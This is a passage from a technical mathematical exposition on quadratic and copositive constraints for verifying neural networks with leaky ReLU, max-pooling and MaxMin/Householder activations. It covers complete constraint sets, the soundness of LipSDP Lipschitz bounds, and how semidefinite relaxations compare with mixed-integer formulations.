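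Products also remain valid when each neuron has its own slope αᵢ, since pᵢ = yᵢ − αᵢxᵢ is still nonnegative. But the slope inequality requires the neurons to share the same function. For example, two neurons with slopes 0.1 and 0.5 and the same input −1 have outputs −0.1 and −0.5, so the chord between those points is vertical.

The function f(x) = φ(x) + φ(−x) shows what the products can do that the slope inequality cannot. It equals (1 − α)|x|, because the two neurons always have opposite signs. Suppose we want to prove that f(x)² is at least some multiple of x². With neuron 1 receiving x and neuron 2 receiving −x, ordinary algebra gives

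f(x)² − (1 − α)²x² = p₁p₂ + q₁q₂ + p₁q₁ + p₂q₂.

The last two terms are zero and the first two are products from the list, so f(x)² ≥ (1 − α)²x². This bound is exact. Without the products, we cannot prove any positive multiple of x² as a lower bound on f(x)². To see this, let x be 1 or −1 with equal weight, and let each neuron return α times its input, so that f is always 0. One of the two neurons has the wrong slope for each x, but the inequalities y ≥ x and y ≥ αx still hold on average. The slope inequality also holds because p₁ and p₂ are both zero.

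### The complete set of constraints

*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes every quadratic constraint without a constant term that a layer satisfies. Such a constraint has the form (x, y)ᵀM(x, y) ≥ 0, where x and y hold the inputs and outputs of all n neurons and M is a symmetric 2n × 2n matrix. The description uses copositive matrices, which are symmetric matrices C such that vᵀCv ≥ 0 for every vector v with no negative entries.

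They first solve the problem for the plain ReLU, then carry the answer over with a lemma on affine transformations. Suppose a new function is built from an old function F as

G(v) = A₀v + A₁F(A₂v).

If G(v) = A₀v + A₁F(A₂v) and A₁ is invertible, every QC for F becomes a QC for G by replacing F's input with A₂v and its output with A₁⁻¹(G(v) − A₀v). If A₂ is also invertible, G has no other QCs. For the leaky ReLU, F is the ReLU, A₀ = αI, A₁ = (1 − α)I and A₂ = I, which applies the bypass form y = αx + (1 − α)r to a whole layer. Both A₁ and A₂ are then invertible when α ≠ 1. For two related activations, MaxMin and Householder, A₂ is singular in the paper's construction, so deriving the complete set of QCs requires a separate argument.

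The result for leaky ReLU is their Corollary 2. Choose a sign for each neuron and put the signs, +1 or −1, on the diagonal of a matrix D. Every input with those signs is x = Dv, where v holds the absolute values of the entries. The output is then y = Kv with

K = αD + ½(1 − α)(I + D).

K is diagonal, with entry 1 for each neuron with a positive input and −α for each neuron with a negative one. Substituting both expressions into the constraint turns it into vᵀM_D v ≥ 0, where

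M_D = DM₁₁D + DM₁₂K + KM₁₂ᵀD + KM₂₂K

and M₁₁, M₁₂ and M₂₂ are the blocks of M. The layer satisfies the constraint if and only if M_D is copositive for all 2ⁿ choices of D.

The proof for a single neuron takes a few lines. The constraint can be written as ax² + 2bxy + cy² ≥ 0, and there are two sign patterns to consider.

- If x ≥ 0, then y = x and the left side is (a + 2b + c)x².
- If x < 0, then y = αx and the left side is (a + 2αb + α²c)x².

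The constraint therefore holds for every x exactly when a + 2b + c ≥ 0 and a + 2αb + α²c ≥ 0. These are the two copositivity conditions, since a 1 × 1 matrix is copositive when its entry is nonnegative. For example, with α = 0.1, the inequality x² ≥ y² holds for every x because the two expressions equal 0 and 0.99. The inequality y² ≥ 0.05x² fails for some x because the expressions equal 0.95 and −0.04. At x = −1, its left side is 0.01 and its right side is 0.05.

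The two conditions also show that the single-neuron list is complete. Let A and B be the two numbers that must be nonnegative. Subtracting A(y − αx)²/(1 − α)² and B(y − x)²/(1 − α)² from the form leaves a remainder that is zero on both lines y = x and y = αx, so the remainder is a multiple of (y − αx)(y − x). Every constraint without a constant term is therefore the sector equation, with a multiplier of either sign, plus squares that are nonnegative for any x and y.

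The proof for n neurons is the same, except that there are 2ⁿ sign patterns instead of two and v has several entries, none of them negative. With more than one entry, a matrix can be copositive without being positive semidefinite. For example, in the constraint 2q₁p₂ ≥ 0 for two neurons, the product is zero unless x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive. For that pattern, M_D is (1 − α)² times the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which has an eigenvalue of −1 and so is not positive semidefinite. It is copositive because 2v₁v₂ cannot be negative when v₁ and v₂ are not.

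### The mirror image

As with the plain ReLU, constraints without a constant term cannot distinguish the leaky ReLU φ(x) from its mirror image −φ(−x), which is the smaller of x and αx. With α = 0.1, the mirror image maps 2 to 0.2 and −2 to −2.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that only the ReLU layer and its mirror image satisfy every constraint in the complete set for the ReLU. The affine lemma extends this result to the leaky ReLU. Their proof uses products of two different neurons, so it needs at least two. With one neuron the result fails, because the identity y = x also satisfies both conditions above. The products ensure that either all neurons are mirrored or none are. For example, if neuron 1 were an ordinary leaky ReLU with input 1 and neuron 2 a mirrored one with input −1, then p₁ would be 0.9 and p₂ would be −0.9, which violates p₁p₂ ≥ 0.

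Adding a constant term removes the ambiguity between the layer and its mirror image, because it allows linear inequalities such as y ≥ x. The mirror image violates this inequality at x = 2, where it gives 0.2, so imposing it on one neuron is enough to exclude the mirrored layer. The complete description can also include the constant, with (v, 1) replacing v. Each of the 2ⁿ conditions then requires a copositive matrix with n + 1 rows instead of n.

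The ambiguity loosens the bounds in some problems but not others. In a feedback loop whose other parts are linear and have no biases, swapping φ for its mirror image only reverses the sign of every signal, so it doesn't affect stability. With biases or an input range that isn't symmetric about zero, the bounds can be much looser, as they were for the single neuron on [−1, 2] without its linear inequalities.

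### Turning copositivity into a semidefinite program

Checking whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for every large matrix. Vahedi Noori and colleagues instead use a standard sufficient condition, which is that the matrix is the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix S and a matrix N with no negative entries. Finding S and N is a semidefinite program. Every copositive matrix up to size 4 × 4 has such a decomposition, but some of size 5 × 5 and larger do not.

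The full program contains one condition of this type for each sign pattern: 16 for four neurons, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. Khalife and colleagues consider the complete set to require too much computation to apply to all the neurons of a network at once, so they apply it to small blocks of ReLUs.

A program that uses only the neuron equations and the products takes less computation. Vahedi Noori and colleagues write the products with a single matrix S + N, but the S part adds a sum of squares, which never helps a proof that needs the total to be negative. They also show that adding the Zames–Falb constraints, a wider family of slope constraints from control engineering that contains the pair inequality above, does not enlarge this program's set of constraints, again because the products already contain them. The complete set can do better than the products because each sign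 pattern gets its own S and N.

They compare the two programs on a recurrent system with four states and four ReLUs, where a factor g scales the effect of the ReLUs on the rest of the system. They bound the gain, which is the largest factor by which the system can amplify a disturbance, measured as a root sum of squares. At g = 0 the ReLUs have no influence, and both programs return the true gain of 39.8. As g grows, the complete set gives the smaller bound. The program with equations and products finds no proof of stability from g = 0.699 on, while the complete set still finds one up to about 1.10. Computing the bound at 20 values of g took 17.5 seconds with the products and 22.1 seconds with the complete set, but the exponential growth has little effect with only four neurons. They do not report where the system becomes unstable, so how far 1.10 is from the true limit is unknown.

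The example uses ReLUs, but it is also relevant to leaky networks, because every leaky network of the following kind can be rewritten as a ReLU network. Consider a recurrent network with state s and neuron inputs Cs, whose next state is As + Bφ(Cs). If φ is a leaky ReLU, substituting y = αx + (1 − α)r gives a plain ReLU network with A + αBC in place of A and (1 − α)B in place of B. The bounds for this network may be tighter or looser than those in the example.

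### Bounding sensitivity with slopes in [α, 1]

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, a semidefinite program that bounds the Lipschitz constant of a network. It compares two inputs and works with the differences Δx in the network's input and Δy in the hidden layer's output. Biases cancel when we subtract, so they play no part. For one hidden layer, f(x) = W¹φ(W⁰x + b⁰) + b¹, with slopes in [α, 1], the program looks for the smallest ρ for which the following matrix is negative semidefinite:

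| | Δx | Δy |
|---|---|---|
| **Δx** | −2αW⁰ᵀTW⁰ − ρI | (1 + α)W⁰ᵀT |
| **Δy** | (1 + α)TW⁰ | −2T + W¹ᵀW¹ |

T is a diagonal matrix of nonnegative multipliers, one for each neuron's slope restriction. The argument used for DeepSDP, with (Δx, Δy) as the common vector, gives ‖W¹Δy‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², so √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

We can work out the bounds by hand for f(x) = φ(x) + φ(−x), whose true Lipschitz constant is 1 − α. Its weight matrices are the column W⁰ = (1, −1) and the row W¹ = (1, 1). Each has norm √2, so the simplest bound, the product of the norms, is 2.

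For LipSDP, choose T = I, so that both neurons have multiplier 1, and ρ = (1 − α)². The top-left entry is −4α − (1 − α)² = −(1 + α)², and the whole matrix is

| | Δx | Δy₁ | Δy₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Δx** | −(1 + α)² | 1 + α | −(1 + α) |
| **Δy₁** | 1 + α | −1 | 1 |
| **Δy₂** | −(1 + α) | 1 | −1 |

This is −wwᵀ with w = (1 + α, −1, 1), so it is negative semidefinite. The bound is 1 − α, the exact value. As an identity, the proof is

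(1 − α)²Δx² − (Δy₁ + Δy₂)² = 2(Δy₁ − αΔx)(Δx − Δy₁) − 2(Δy₂ + αΔx)(Δy₂ + Δx) + ((1 + α)Δx − Δy₁ + Δy₂)².

The first two terms on the right, signs included, are the slope restrictions of the two neurons, and the last is a square.

The slopes of the leaky ReLU also lie in [0, 1], and using only this range gives a bound of 1. The bound cannot be lower, because the range also covers the plain ReLU, for which f(x) = |x|. For α = 0.1, the three methods give 2, 1 and 0.9. Accounting for the lower slope α reduces the bound from 1 to 0.99 when α = 0.01, and from 1 to 0.5 when α = 0.5.

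The lower slope α is harder to use during training, when the weights are also unknown. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) set α = 0 in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* because the term −2αW⁰ᵀTW⁰ makes the constraint non-convex in the weights. That value is exact for the ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent but loose for a leaky ReLU.

### Why the pair constraints fail for differences

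The original LipSDP paper also allows T to include the pair terms λᵢⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ, which Pauli and colleagues showed is wrong. The pair inequality applies to two neurons at one network input, where both points lie on the graph of φ. LipSDP uses the changes in each neuron's input and output between two network inputs, and the points (Δxᵢ, Δyᵢ) and (Δxⱼ, Δyⱼ) need not lie on any common graph with slopes in [α, 1].

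Their counterexample moves one ReLU's input from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1. (They report a value of −2 for the constraint, but their numbers give −3. Both are negative, so the constraint is violated either way.) The constraint also fails for a leaky ReLU with α = 0.1. If we plot each neuron's change in output against its change in input, the first neuron is at (1.5, 0.15) and the second is at (1, 1), and the line through them has slope −1.7.

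The unsound version can certify a false bound. Take f(x) = φ(x + 1) − φ(x) again, where the pair inequality gave the exact upper bound on the output. Here W⁰ is the column (1, 1) and W¹ is the row (1, −1). If T = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ, then TW⁰ = 0 and −2T + W¹ᵀW¹ = −T, so the matrix is negative semidefinite for every positive ρ. The program would certify that f is constant, although f rises with slope 1 − α between −1 and 0. The sound version with T = I gives the correct Lipschitz bound, 1 − α. Pauli and colleagues construct a similar failure from a two-neuron network that approximates a cosine.

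The version of LipSDP with pair terms can return bounds below the true Lipschitz constant, but the versions with one multiplier per neuron or one per layer are unaffected. Fazlyab and colleagues had reported that the bounds from the pair-term version almost equaled a simple lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Since that version's bounds can be too low, this closeness is not evidence of accuracy.

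The slope restrictions of the individual neurons describe the differences exactly, so knowing that all neurons share one function adds no information about them. For a leaky ReLU, as for a ReLU, the possible pairs of input and output differences fill the whole wedge that the slope restriction allows. Since the neurons' inputs can be chosen independently, each neuron's pair can lie anywhere in its own wedge, whatever the others do.

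Even so, they are not the only useful constraints. Vahedi Noori and colleagues found that any two neurons with slopes in [0, 1] satisfy

(Δx₁ − Δx₂)² + 2Δy₁Δy₂ ≥ 0.

If Δx₁ and Δx₂ have the same sign, so do Δy₁ and Δy₂, and both terms are nonnegative. If the signs differ, Δy₁Δy₂ is at least Δx₁Δx₂, and the left side is at least Δx₁² + Δx₂². For a leaky ReLU, we can apply the inequality to r instead of y, which replaces each Δy with (Δy − αΔx)/(1 − α).

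They also derive the complete set of incremental constraints for ReLU layers. Each input in a pair has its own sign pattern, so there are 4ⁿ copositivity conditions, each on a matrix with 2n rows. Substituting r for y also extends this set to the leaky ReLU, because the substitution is linear and applies equally to differences.

Their test network has three inputs, hidden layers of two neurons and one neuron, and two outputs. All the activations are ReLUs.

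| Method | Bound on the Lipschitz constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Slope restriction per neuron | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| The same plus the new pair inequality | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Complete incremental set, relaxed | 1.1817 | 3.6 s |

The product of the weight norms is about 2.53. Sampling ten million random pairs of inputs gave a largest ratio of 1.1817, which matches the last bound in every printed digit. The true constant cannot be smaller, because the network is linear when all three neurons are active, and the norm of W²W¹W⁰ is 1.1817. The complete set was exact here even though its matrices are 6 × 6, a size at which the copositivity relaxation can be inexact. The new pair inequality did not improve the bound, so the gain comes from other constraints, which nobody has yet isolated in a simple form.

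### Results on leaky ReLU networks

Numerical results on leaky ReLU networks appear to be scarce. In the LipSDP paper, Fazlyab and colleagues trained leaky ReLU and ReLU networks with three hidden layers on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, until each reached 97% test accuracy. The leaky ReLU networks had larger Lipschitz constants than ReLU networks of the same shape. The networks were trained separately and ended with different weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the activation function.

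Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns the plain ReLU. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) derives constraints that link the values of a single ReLU at different times, and leaves layers of ReLUs to future work. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) covers layers and reports tighter stability and gain certificates than methods based on slopes alone. Both results can be applied to a leaky ReLU by writing r = (y − αx)/(1 − α) at each time step, but the improvement on leaky networks has not yet been measured.

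*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) treats the leaky ReLU only as one member of a wider class. It states the incremental constraint for any slope range, including the leaky ReLU's [α, 1], with a diagonal matrix of multipliers. It also defines a class of activations with slopes in [0, 1] that includes the leaky ReLU. An analysis that uses only membership in that class replaces the lower slope limit α with 0, which raises the bound from 0.9 to 1 in the two-neuron example with α = 0.1.

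## How can the maximum of several inputs be written with quadratic constraints?

Max-pooling takes its maximum over a small window that moves across an array of numbers. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, give 2×2 and 3×3 as the typical window sizes, so each output is usually the maximum of four or nine inputs. The maximum of two is the simplest case, and three conditions describe it exactly:

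y ≥ x₁, y ≥ x₂, (y − x₁)(y − x₂) = 0.

The equation makes y equal to one of the inputs, and the inequalities rule out the smaller one. For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1, the equation allows y = 2 or y = −1, and y ≥ x₁ rules out −1.

These are the ReLU conditions in shifted form. Let r = y − x₂ and u = x₁ − x₂. The three conditions become r ≥ u, r ≥ 0 and r(r − u) = 0, so r = max(0, u) and

y = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

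This is the rewriting with one ReLU and a linear path that carries x₂ around it.

### Three or more inputs

For k inputs, the matching equation is (y − x₁)(y − x₂)⋯(y − x_k) = 0. The product contains yᵏ, so with three inputs the equation is already cubic and cannot be used as a quadratic constraint.

Setting (y − xᵢ)(y − xⱼ) to zero for every pair of inputs does not work either. For the inputs 2, 1 and 0, the maximum is y = 2, but (y − x₂)(y − x₃) = 1·2 = 2. The inequality (y − xᵢ)(y − xⱼ) ≥ 0 does hold for every pair, since y is at least as large as both inputs, but it puts no upper limit on y. For the same inputs, y = 100 satisfies all the pair inequalities and all the conditions y ≥ xᵢ.

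One way to restore the upper limit is a tree of pairwise maxima. For four inputs, let

m₁ = max(x₁, x₂), m₂ = max(x₃, x₄), y = max(m₁, m₂),

and describe each of the three maxima by the conditions above. A tree for k inputs always has k − 1 maxima, whatever the pairing. It adds k − 2 intermediate variables and 3(k − 1) constraints.

The other way gives each input a selector weight λᵢ:

y ≥ xᵢ, λᵢ ≥ 0, λ₁ + … + λ_k = 1, λᵢ(y − xᵢ) = 0.

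Because the weights add up to 1, at least one of them is not zero, and for that input the last equation gives y = xᵢ. Since y ≥ xᵢ for every i, this input is the largest. When two inputs tie for the largest, they can share the weight in any proportion.

| | 2×2 window | 3×3 window |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 4 | 9 |
| Tree: extra variables | 2 | 7 |
| Tree: constraints | 9 | 24 |
| Selectors: extra variables | 4 | 9 |
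| Selectors: constraints | 13 | 28 |
| Pair inequalities (y − xᵢ)(y − xⱼ) ≥ 0 | 6 | 36 |

The pair inequalities are redundant in both descriptions, but a proof by multipliers can need them. Let sᵢ = y − xᵢ be the gap between the maximum and input i. For three inputs, (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)² ≥ s₁² + s₂² + s₃² holds because the difference is twice the sum of the three pair products, which are nonnegative. Multipliers on the selector conditions alone cannot prove this, because those conditions hold on average over two points where the inequality fails. The points have gaps (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), both with λ₃ = 1. The selector equations hold at each point, and every gap averages zero, so y ≥ xᵢ holds on average. But at both points the left side is 0 and the right side is 2.

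With pre-activation bounds, we can sometimes remove inputs from the pooling window before writing the constraints. If one input is always at least 1.2 and another is never above 1, the second cannot be the maximum, so we can drop it. Anderson and colleagues find such inputs by solving a small linear program for each pair while they compute the coefficients of their formulation.

### Selector weights in a semidefinite program

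Taken literally, the selector conditions are exact. A semidefinite program imposes them only on average, however, and then they put no limit on y at all. Take two inputs in [−1, 1] and two points with equal weight:

- x = (1, −1), λ = (1.5, −0.5), y = 2;
- x = (−1, 1), λ = (−0.5, 1.5), y = 2.

Each λᵢ averages 0.5, which satisfies λᵢ ≥ 0. The product λ₁(y − x₁) is 1.5 at the first point and −1.5 at the second, so it averages zero, and so does λ₂(y − x₂). The relaxation therefore allows y = 2, although no input exceeds 1. Replacing 1.5 and −0.5 with ½ + K and ½ − K gives y = 2K for any K. With two inputs, adding the equation (y − x₁)(y − x₂) = 0 would exclude these points, but with three or more there is no such equation to add.

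Here the weights still add up to 1 at each point. If the program contains only the linear equation λ₁ + … + λ_k = 1, even this can fail, since half of the points could have weights that are all zero while the other half have weights that add up to 2. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* that if the program contains both a linear equation and its squared version, here (λ₁ + … + λ_k)² = 1, the equation holds at every point in the average. Replacing λ_k with 1 minus the other weights has the same effect and removes a variable.

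Inequalities have no equally simple remedy. Brown and colleagues explain that a semidefinite relaxation requires the average of a slack variable (the amount by which an inequality holds) to be nonnegative, but allows negative values at individual points. The usual response is to require that products of nonnegative quantities also be nonnegative. Adding λᵢλⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair excludes the two points above, because λ₁λ₂ is −0.75 at both. Since the weights sum to 1, these constraints also imply λᵢ² ≤ λᵢ, which keeps the weights bounded.

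Wang, Jha and Dvijotham (2023), in *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification*, describe a selector version of the ReLU: s(s − 1) = 0, (s − ½)x ≥ 0 and y = sx, where s marks the active piece. They note that equivalent quadratic descriptions can relax to different semidefinite programs, and leave open which is better. The usual equation y(y − x) = 0 gives y² = xy, so a limit on x also limits y². In the selector version, y appears only linearly, so the relaxation places no upper limit on y² unless the program includes one separately. The same is true when selector weights describe max-pooling. The missing limit matters in deeper networks, where the next layer's constraints use y².

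### How tight are the relaxations?

Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and consider the largest y that each relaxation allows at x₁ = x₂ = −0.5, where the true maximum is −0.5.

**One ReLU.** The difference u = x₁ − x₂ lies in [−2, 2], and the upper edge of the triangle relaxation for max(0, u) is 1 + u/2. Substituting it into y = x₂ + max(0, u) gives

y ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2,

which is 0.5 at the chosen point.

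**Quadratic constraints.** Let m = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and δ = (x₁ − x₂)/2. The equation (y − x₁)(y − x₂) = 0 becomes (y − m)² = δ², and adding x₁² ≤ 1 to x₂² ≤ 1 gives m² + δ² ≤ 1. Together they give (y − m)² + m² ≤ 1. The proof by multipliers is the identity

1 + m/2 − (√3/2)(y − m) = ½(1 − m² − (y − m)²) + ½(m + ½)² + ½(y − m − √3/2)².

Nothing on the right can be negative. At m = −0.5, y − m ≤ √3/2, so y is at most about 0.366. The relaxation reaches this value by averaging the points x = (0.366, −1.366) and x = (−1.366, 0.366). Both points have a maximum of 0.366, and each input has a mean square of 1 across the two points.

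Both points are true input-output pairs of the maximum, so no further constraint that the maximum satisfies for all real inputs could lower the bound. The looseness comes entirely from the description of the input box, which allows one input to lie below −1 at each point.

**A product of two input limits.** The inequality (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) ≥ 0 holds throughout the box, but it fails at both points, where the product is 1.366·(−0.366) = −0.5. In terms of m and δ it reads δ² ≤ (1 + m)². Adding m² + δ² ≤ 1 and dividing by 2 gives δ² ≤ 1 + m, so

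(y − m)² ≤ 1 + m.

When m averages −0.5, the average of (y − m)² is at most 0.5 and the average of y − m is at most 0.707, so the bound on the average of y drops to about 0.207. Four true input-output pairs reach this bound on average. Their inputs are (0.707, −0.707), (−0.293, −1.707) and the same two with their entries swapped.

**The best concave bound.** The larger and the smaller input add up to x₁ + x₂, and the smaller one is at least −1. Hence

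y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 1,

which is 0 at the chosen point. No convex relaxation can do better, because (−0.5, −0.5) is the average of (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and both have a maximum of 0.

The same formulas give the upper bounds at other points with x₁ = x₂:

| x₁ = x₂ | One ReLU | SDP with xᵢ² ≤ 1 | SDP with the product added | Best concave bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.089 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
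| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.366 | 0.207 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.718 | 0.616 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The single ReLU does worst at the corner (−1, −1). This is the only input vector in the box with x₁ + x₂ = −2, so there are no others to average over. The maximum there is −1, but the triangle allows 0 because it uses the range of x₁ − x₂ and ignores where x₁ and x₂ lie in their own ranges.

The simplest repair is to add the linear inequality y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 1 to the program. Products can also do it. Let w = x₁ + x₂ + 1 − y, which equals the smaller input plus 1. Then

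2w = w(y − x₁) + w(y − x₂) + w(1 − y) + w².

Each product on the right is nonnegative in the box because all its factors are. A program with the three products as constraints therefore proves w ≥ 0, and its bound at the chosen point is exactly 0.

### Borrowing from mixed-integer formulations

Anderson and colleagues reach the same inequality from mixed-integer programming. They give each input a variable zᵢ that is 1 if that input is the largest and 0 otherwise, and describe the maximum by linear inequalities in x, y and z. A solver first lets each zᵢ take any value from 0 to 1, and a formulation is better the fewer points (x, y) this linear relaxation allows. They call a formulation sharp if the relaxation allows exactly the convex hull of the graph, and ideal if, in addition, every corner of the relaxation has all zᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

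The standard "big-M" formulation of the example has the upper limits y ≤ x₁ + 2z₂ and y ≤ x₂ + 2z₁. Since z₁ + z₂ = 1, their average is y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, which gives the same 0.5 as the single ReLU. Anderson and colleagues show that this weakness can be arbitrarily large. For the ReLU of a sum of n inputs in [−γ, γ], with n even, there is a point where the big-M relaxation allows an output of γn/2 and the convex hull allows only 0. With γ = 1 and n = 2, this is the error of 1 at the corner of the box, once the sign of x₂ is changed.

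Their sharp formulation adds inequalities that mix the inputs. For a pooling window whose inputs lie in the intervals [lᵢ, uᵢ], many of them coincide, and one remains for each subset S of the inputs:

y ≤ Σ_{i in S} (xᵢ − lᵢ(1 − zᵢ)) + Σ_{i not in S} uᵢzᵢ.

Each inequality holds because its right side is at least the largest input. If input j is the largest, then zⱼ = 1 and the other zᵢ are 0. When j is in S, the right side is xⱼ plus the nonnegative terms xᵢ − lᵢ for the other i in S. When j is not in S, the right side is uⱼ plus the terms xᵢ − lᵢ for all i in S, and uⱼ ≥ xⱼ. In the example, the subset with both inputs gives y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 1, the empty subset gives y ≤ 1, and the two single-input subsets give the big-M rows.

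There are 16 such inequalities for a 2×2 window and 512 for a 3×3 window, but the solver does not have to include them all at once. For a given x and z, the tightest one includes input i in S whenever xᵢ − lᵢ(1 − zᵢ) is smaller than uᵢzᵢ, so finding it takes one comparison per input. The paper's general result covers the maximum of several affine functions of the previous layer's values. It has far more inequalities, but the solver can still find the most violated one quickly.

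Anderson and colleagues also give an ideal formulation that avoids the long list by keeping a separate copy of the input vector for each possible winner. Copy i equals x if input i is the largest and 0 otherwise. They report that it can perform poorly in practice because of the many extra variables. A semidefinite program with selector weights already contains these copies, since its matrix has an entry for every product λᵢxⱼ. What it lacks are the limits on them, which are

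λᵢ(xⱼ − lⱼ) ≥ 0 and λᵢ(uⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0 for all i and j.

With these limits and the squared equation for the sum of the weights, the averages of λᵢ and λᵢxⱼ satisfy every condition Anderson and colleagues need for a sharp formulation. So the semidefinite relaxation is at least as tight as the convex hull over the box. In the example, each input gets half the weight and the bound is 0. The relaxation has 2k² more constraints per window, or 32 for a 2×2 window and 162 for a 3×3 window.

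The semidefinite program still has an advantage when the inputs satisfy a joint quadratic limit. If x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, then m² + δ² ≤ ½, and at x₁ = x₂ = 0 the quadratic constraints give y ≤ 0.707. No convex relaxation can give a smaller bound there, because the inputs (0.707, −0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707) both have maximum 0.707 and average to zero. The linear inequalities for the box [−1, 1]² give y ≤ 1.

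### The complete set for one window

We chose the constraints in the examples so far by hand. We can also use the method that Vahedi Noori and colleagues apply to the ReLU to describe every quadratic constraint without a constant term that the maximum satisfies. We write the constraint as zᵀMz ≥ 0 with z = (x₁, …, x_k, y), and split the input space into k regions according to which input is largest.

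In region i, let t = xᵢ = y. Every other input is xⱼ = t − sⱼ with a gap sⱼ ≥ 0, while t can be any real number. Substituting these into the constraint gives

at² + 2t(bᵀs) + sᵀCs ≥ 0,

where s holds the k − 1 gaps, and M determines the number a, the vector b and the matrix C. The number a is the sum of all the entries of M, so it is the same in every region. Minimising over t gives the condition for region i:

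- if a is positive, C − bbᵀ/a is copositive;
- if a is zero, b is zero and C is copositive.

A negative a always fails. The maximum satisfies the constraint if and only if the condition holds in all k regions.

With two inputs there is only one gap, s. A quadratic form does not change when t and s both change sign, so if it is nonnegative for every t and every s ≥ 0, it is nonnegative for every t and s. The two conditions are then ordinary semidefinite ones. The quadratic form must be nonnegative for all real x₁ and x₂, both when y is replaced with x₁ and when y is replaced with x₂. For example, x₁² + x₂² ≥ y² is valid because the substitutions leave x₂² and x₁². The inequality y² ≥ x₁x₂ fails at (−1, −2), where the maximum is −1, so the left side is 1 and the right side is 2.

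Two inputs also need no constraint of this kind beyond the equation. Because the form (y − x₁)(y − x₂) takes both positive and negative values, the S-procedure is lossless for this single equation. Every valid constraint without a constant term is therefore a multiple of the equation plus a nonnegative form.

With three or more inputs, some constraints satisfy the copositive conditions but not the semidefinite ones. For example, in region 3 the pair inequality 2(y − x₁)(y − x₂) ≥ 0 becomes 2s₁s₂ ≥ 0, which holds when the gaps s₁ and s₂ are nonnegative but not for all real values.

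The complete set also contains an upper limit on y that needs no extra variables. For k inputs,

(k − 2)(s₁² + … + s_k²) − 2 Σ_{i<j} sᵢsⱼ ≥ 0.

At least one gap is zero. When we remove it, the left side becomes the sum of (sᵢ − sⱼ)² over all pairs of the remaining gaps, which proves the inequality. If x̄ is the mean of the inputs, an equivalent form is

(y − x̄)² ≤ ((k − 1)/k) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

In statistics, this is Samuelson's inequality, which limits how far one observation can lie from the mean. For the inputs 2, 1 and 0, it limits y to at most 1 + 2/√3 ≈ 2.15, which excludes y = 100. It also bounds y², which the selector weights do not.

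On its own, the inequality admits some points where y is not the maximum. For example, if three inputs have gaps (1, 1, 4), y is larger than every input, yet the left side is 18 − 18 = 0. The inequality stays valid if we first multiply each gap by any positive number, because at least one gap is still zero when y is the maximum. Multiplying the third gap by ¼ gives (1, 1, 1), and the left side becomes 3 − 6 = −3. Every point whose gaps are all positive violates the inequality for some choice of multipliers, so the inequalities for all choices, together with y ≥ xᵢ, describe the maximum exactly. The solver can choose the multipliers if it searches over the complete set.

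For small windows, this search can be done exactly as a semidefinite program. The decomposition of copositive matrices is exact up to size 4 × 4, and a window of k inputs has k − 1 gaps in each region. The complete set without constant terms can therefore be computed exactly for up to five inputs. A constant term adds one nonnegative entry, which lowers the limit to four inputs, or a 2×2 window. For a 3×3 window, the decomposition is only a sufficient condition for copositivity.

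A layer with several windows has a region for every combination of which input is largest in each window, so ten 2×2 windows already have 4¹⁰, or about a million, regions. It is more practical to use a separate set of constraints for each window. Constraints without a constant also cannot distinguish the maximum from its mirror image, the minimum. The inequalities y ≥ xᵢ remove that ambiguity, as y ≥ x did for the leaky ReLU.

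Even the complete set of constraints can still give a loose bound if the inputs are poorly described. Suppose the only input constraints are that xᵢ² ≤ 1 and that the inputs average zero. Samuelson's inequality then gives y ≤ √(k − 1), which is 2.83 for a 3×3 window, although y can never exceed 1. No other constraint on the maximum can lower this bound, because the average of nine true input-output pairs attains it. In each pair, a different input is 2.83 and the other eight are −0.35. A program for pooling should therefore include the limit y ≤ max uᵢ.

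### MaxMin and Householder activations

Some networks use a layer that returns both the larger and the smaller of two inputs. This is the MaxMin activation, and it preserves the length of the input vector, since it only sorts the pair. It is a special case of the Householder activation, which takes a vector v and a fixed vector h of length 1 and returns

v if hᵀv ≥ 0, and v − 2(hᵀv)h otherwise.

The second formula reflects v across the plane perpendicular to h. For h = (1, −1)/√2, the condition hᵀv ≥ 0 means v₁ ≥ v₂, and the reflection swaps the two entries.

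Vahedi Noori and colleagues derive the complete set for these activations directly. Let K₁ = I and K₋₁ = I − 2hhᵀ be the matrices of the two pieces. The activation satisfies the constraint with matrix M if and only if

(I, K_d)ᵀ M (I, K_d) is positive semidefinite for d = 1 and d = −1,

where (I, K_d) stacks I on top of K_d. In one direction, the output always equals K_d v for one of the two values of d, so the two conditions imply the constraint. In the other direction, suppose the condition fails for some d, so that the form is negative at some vector v. It is also negative at −v. One of these two vectors lies on the side of the plane where piece d applies, and there the activation violates the constraint.

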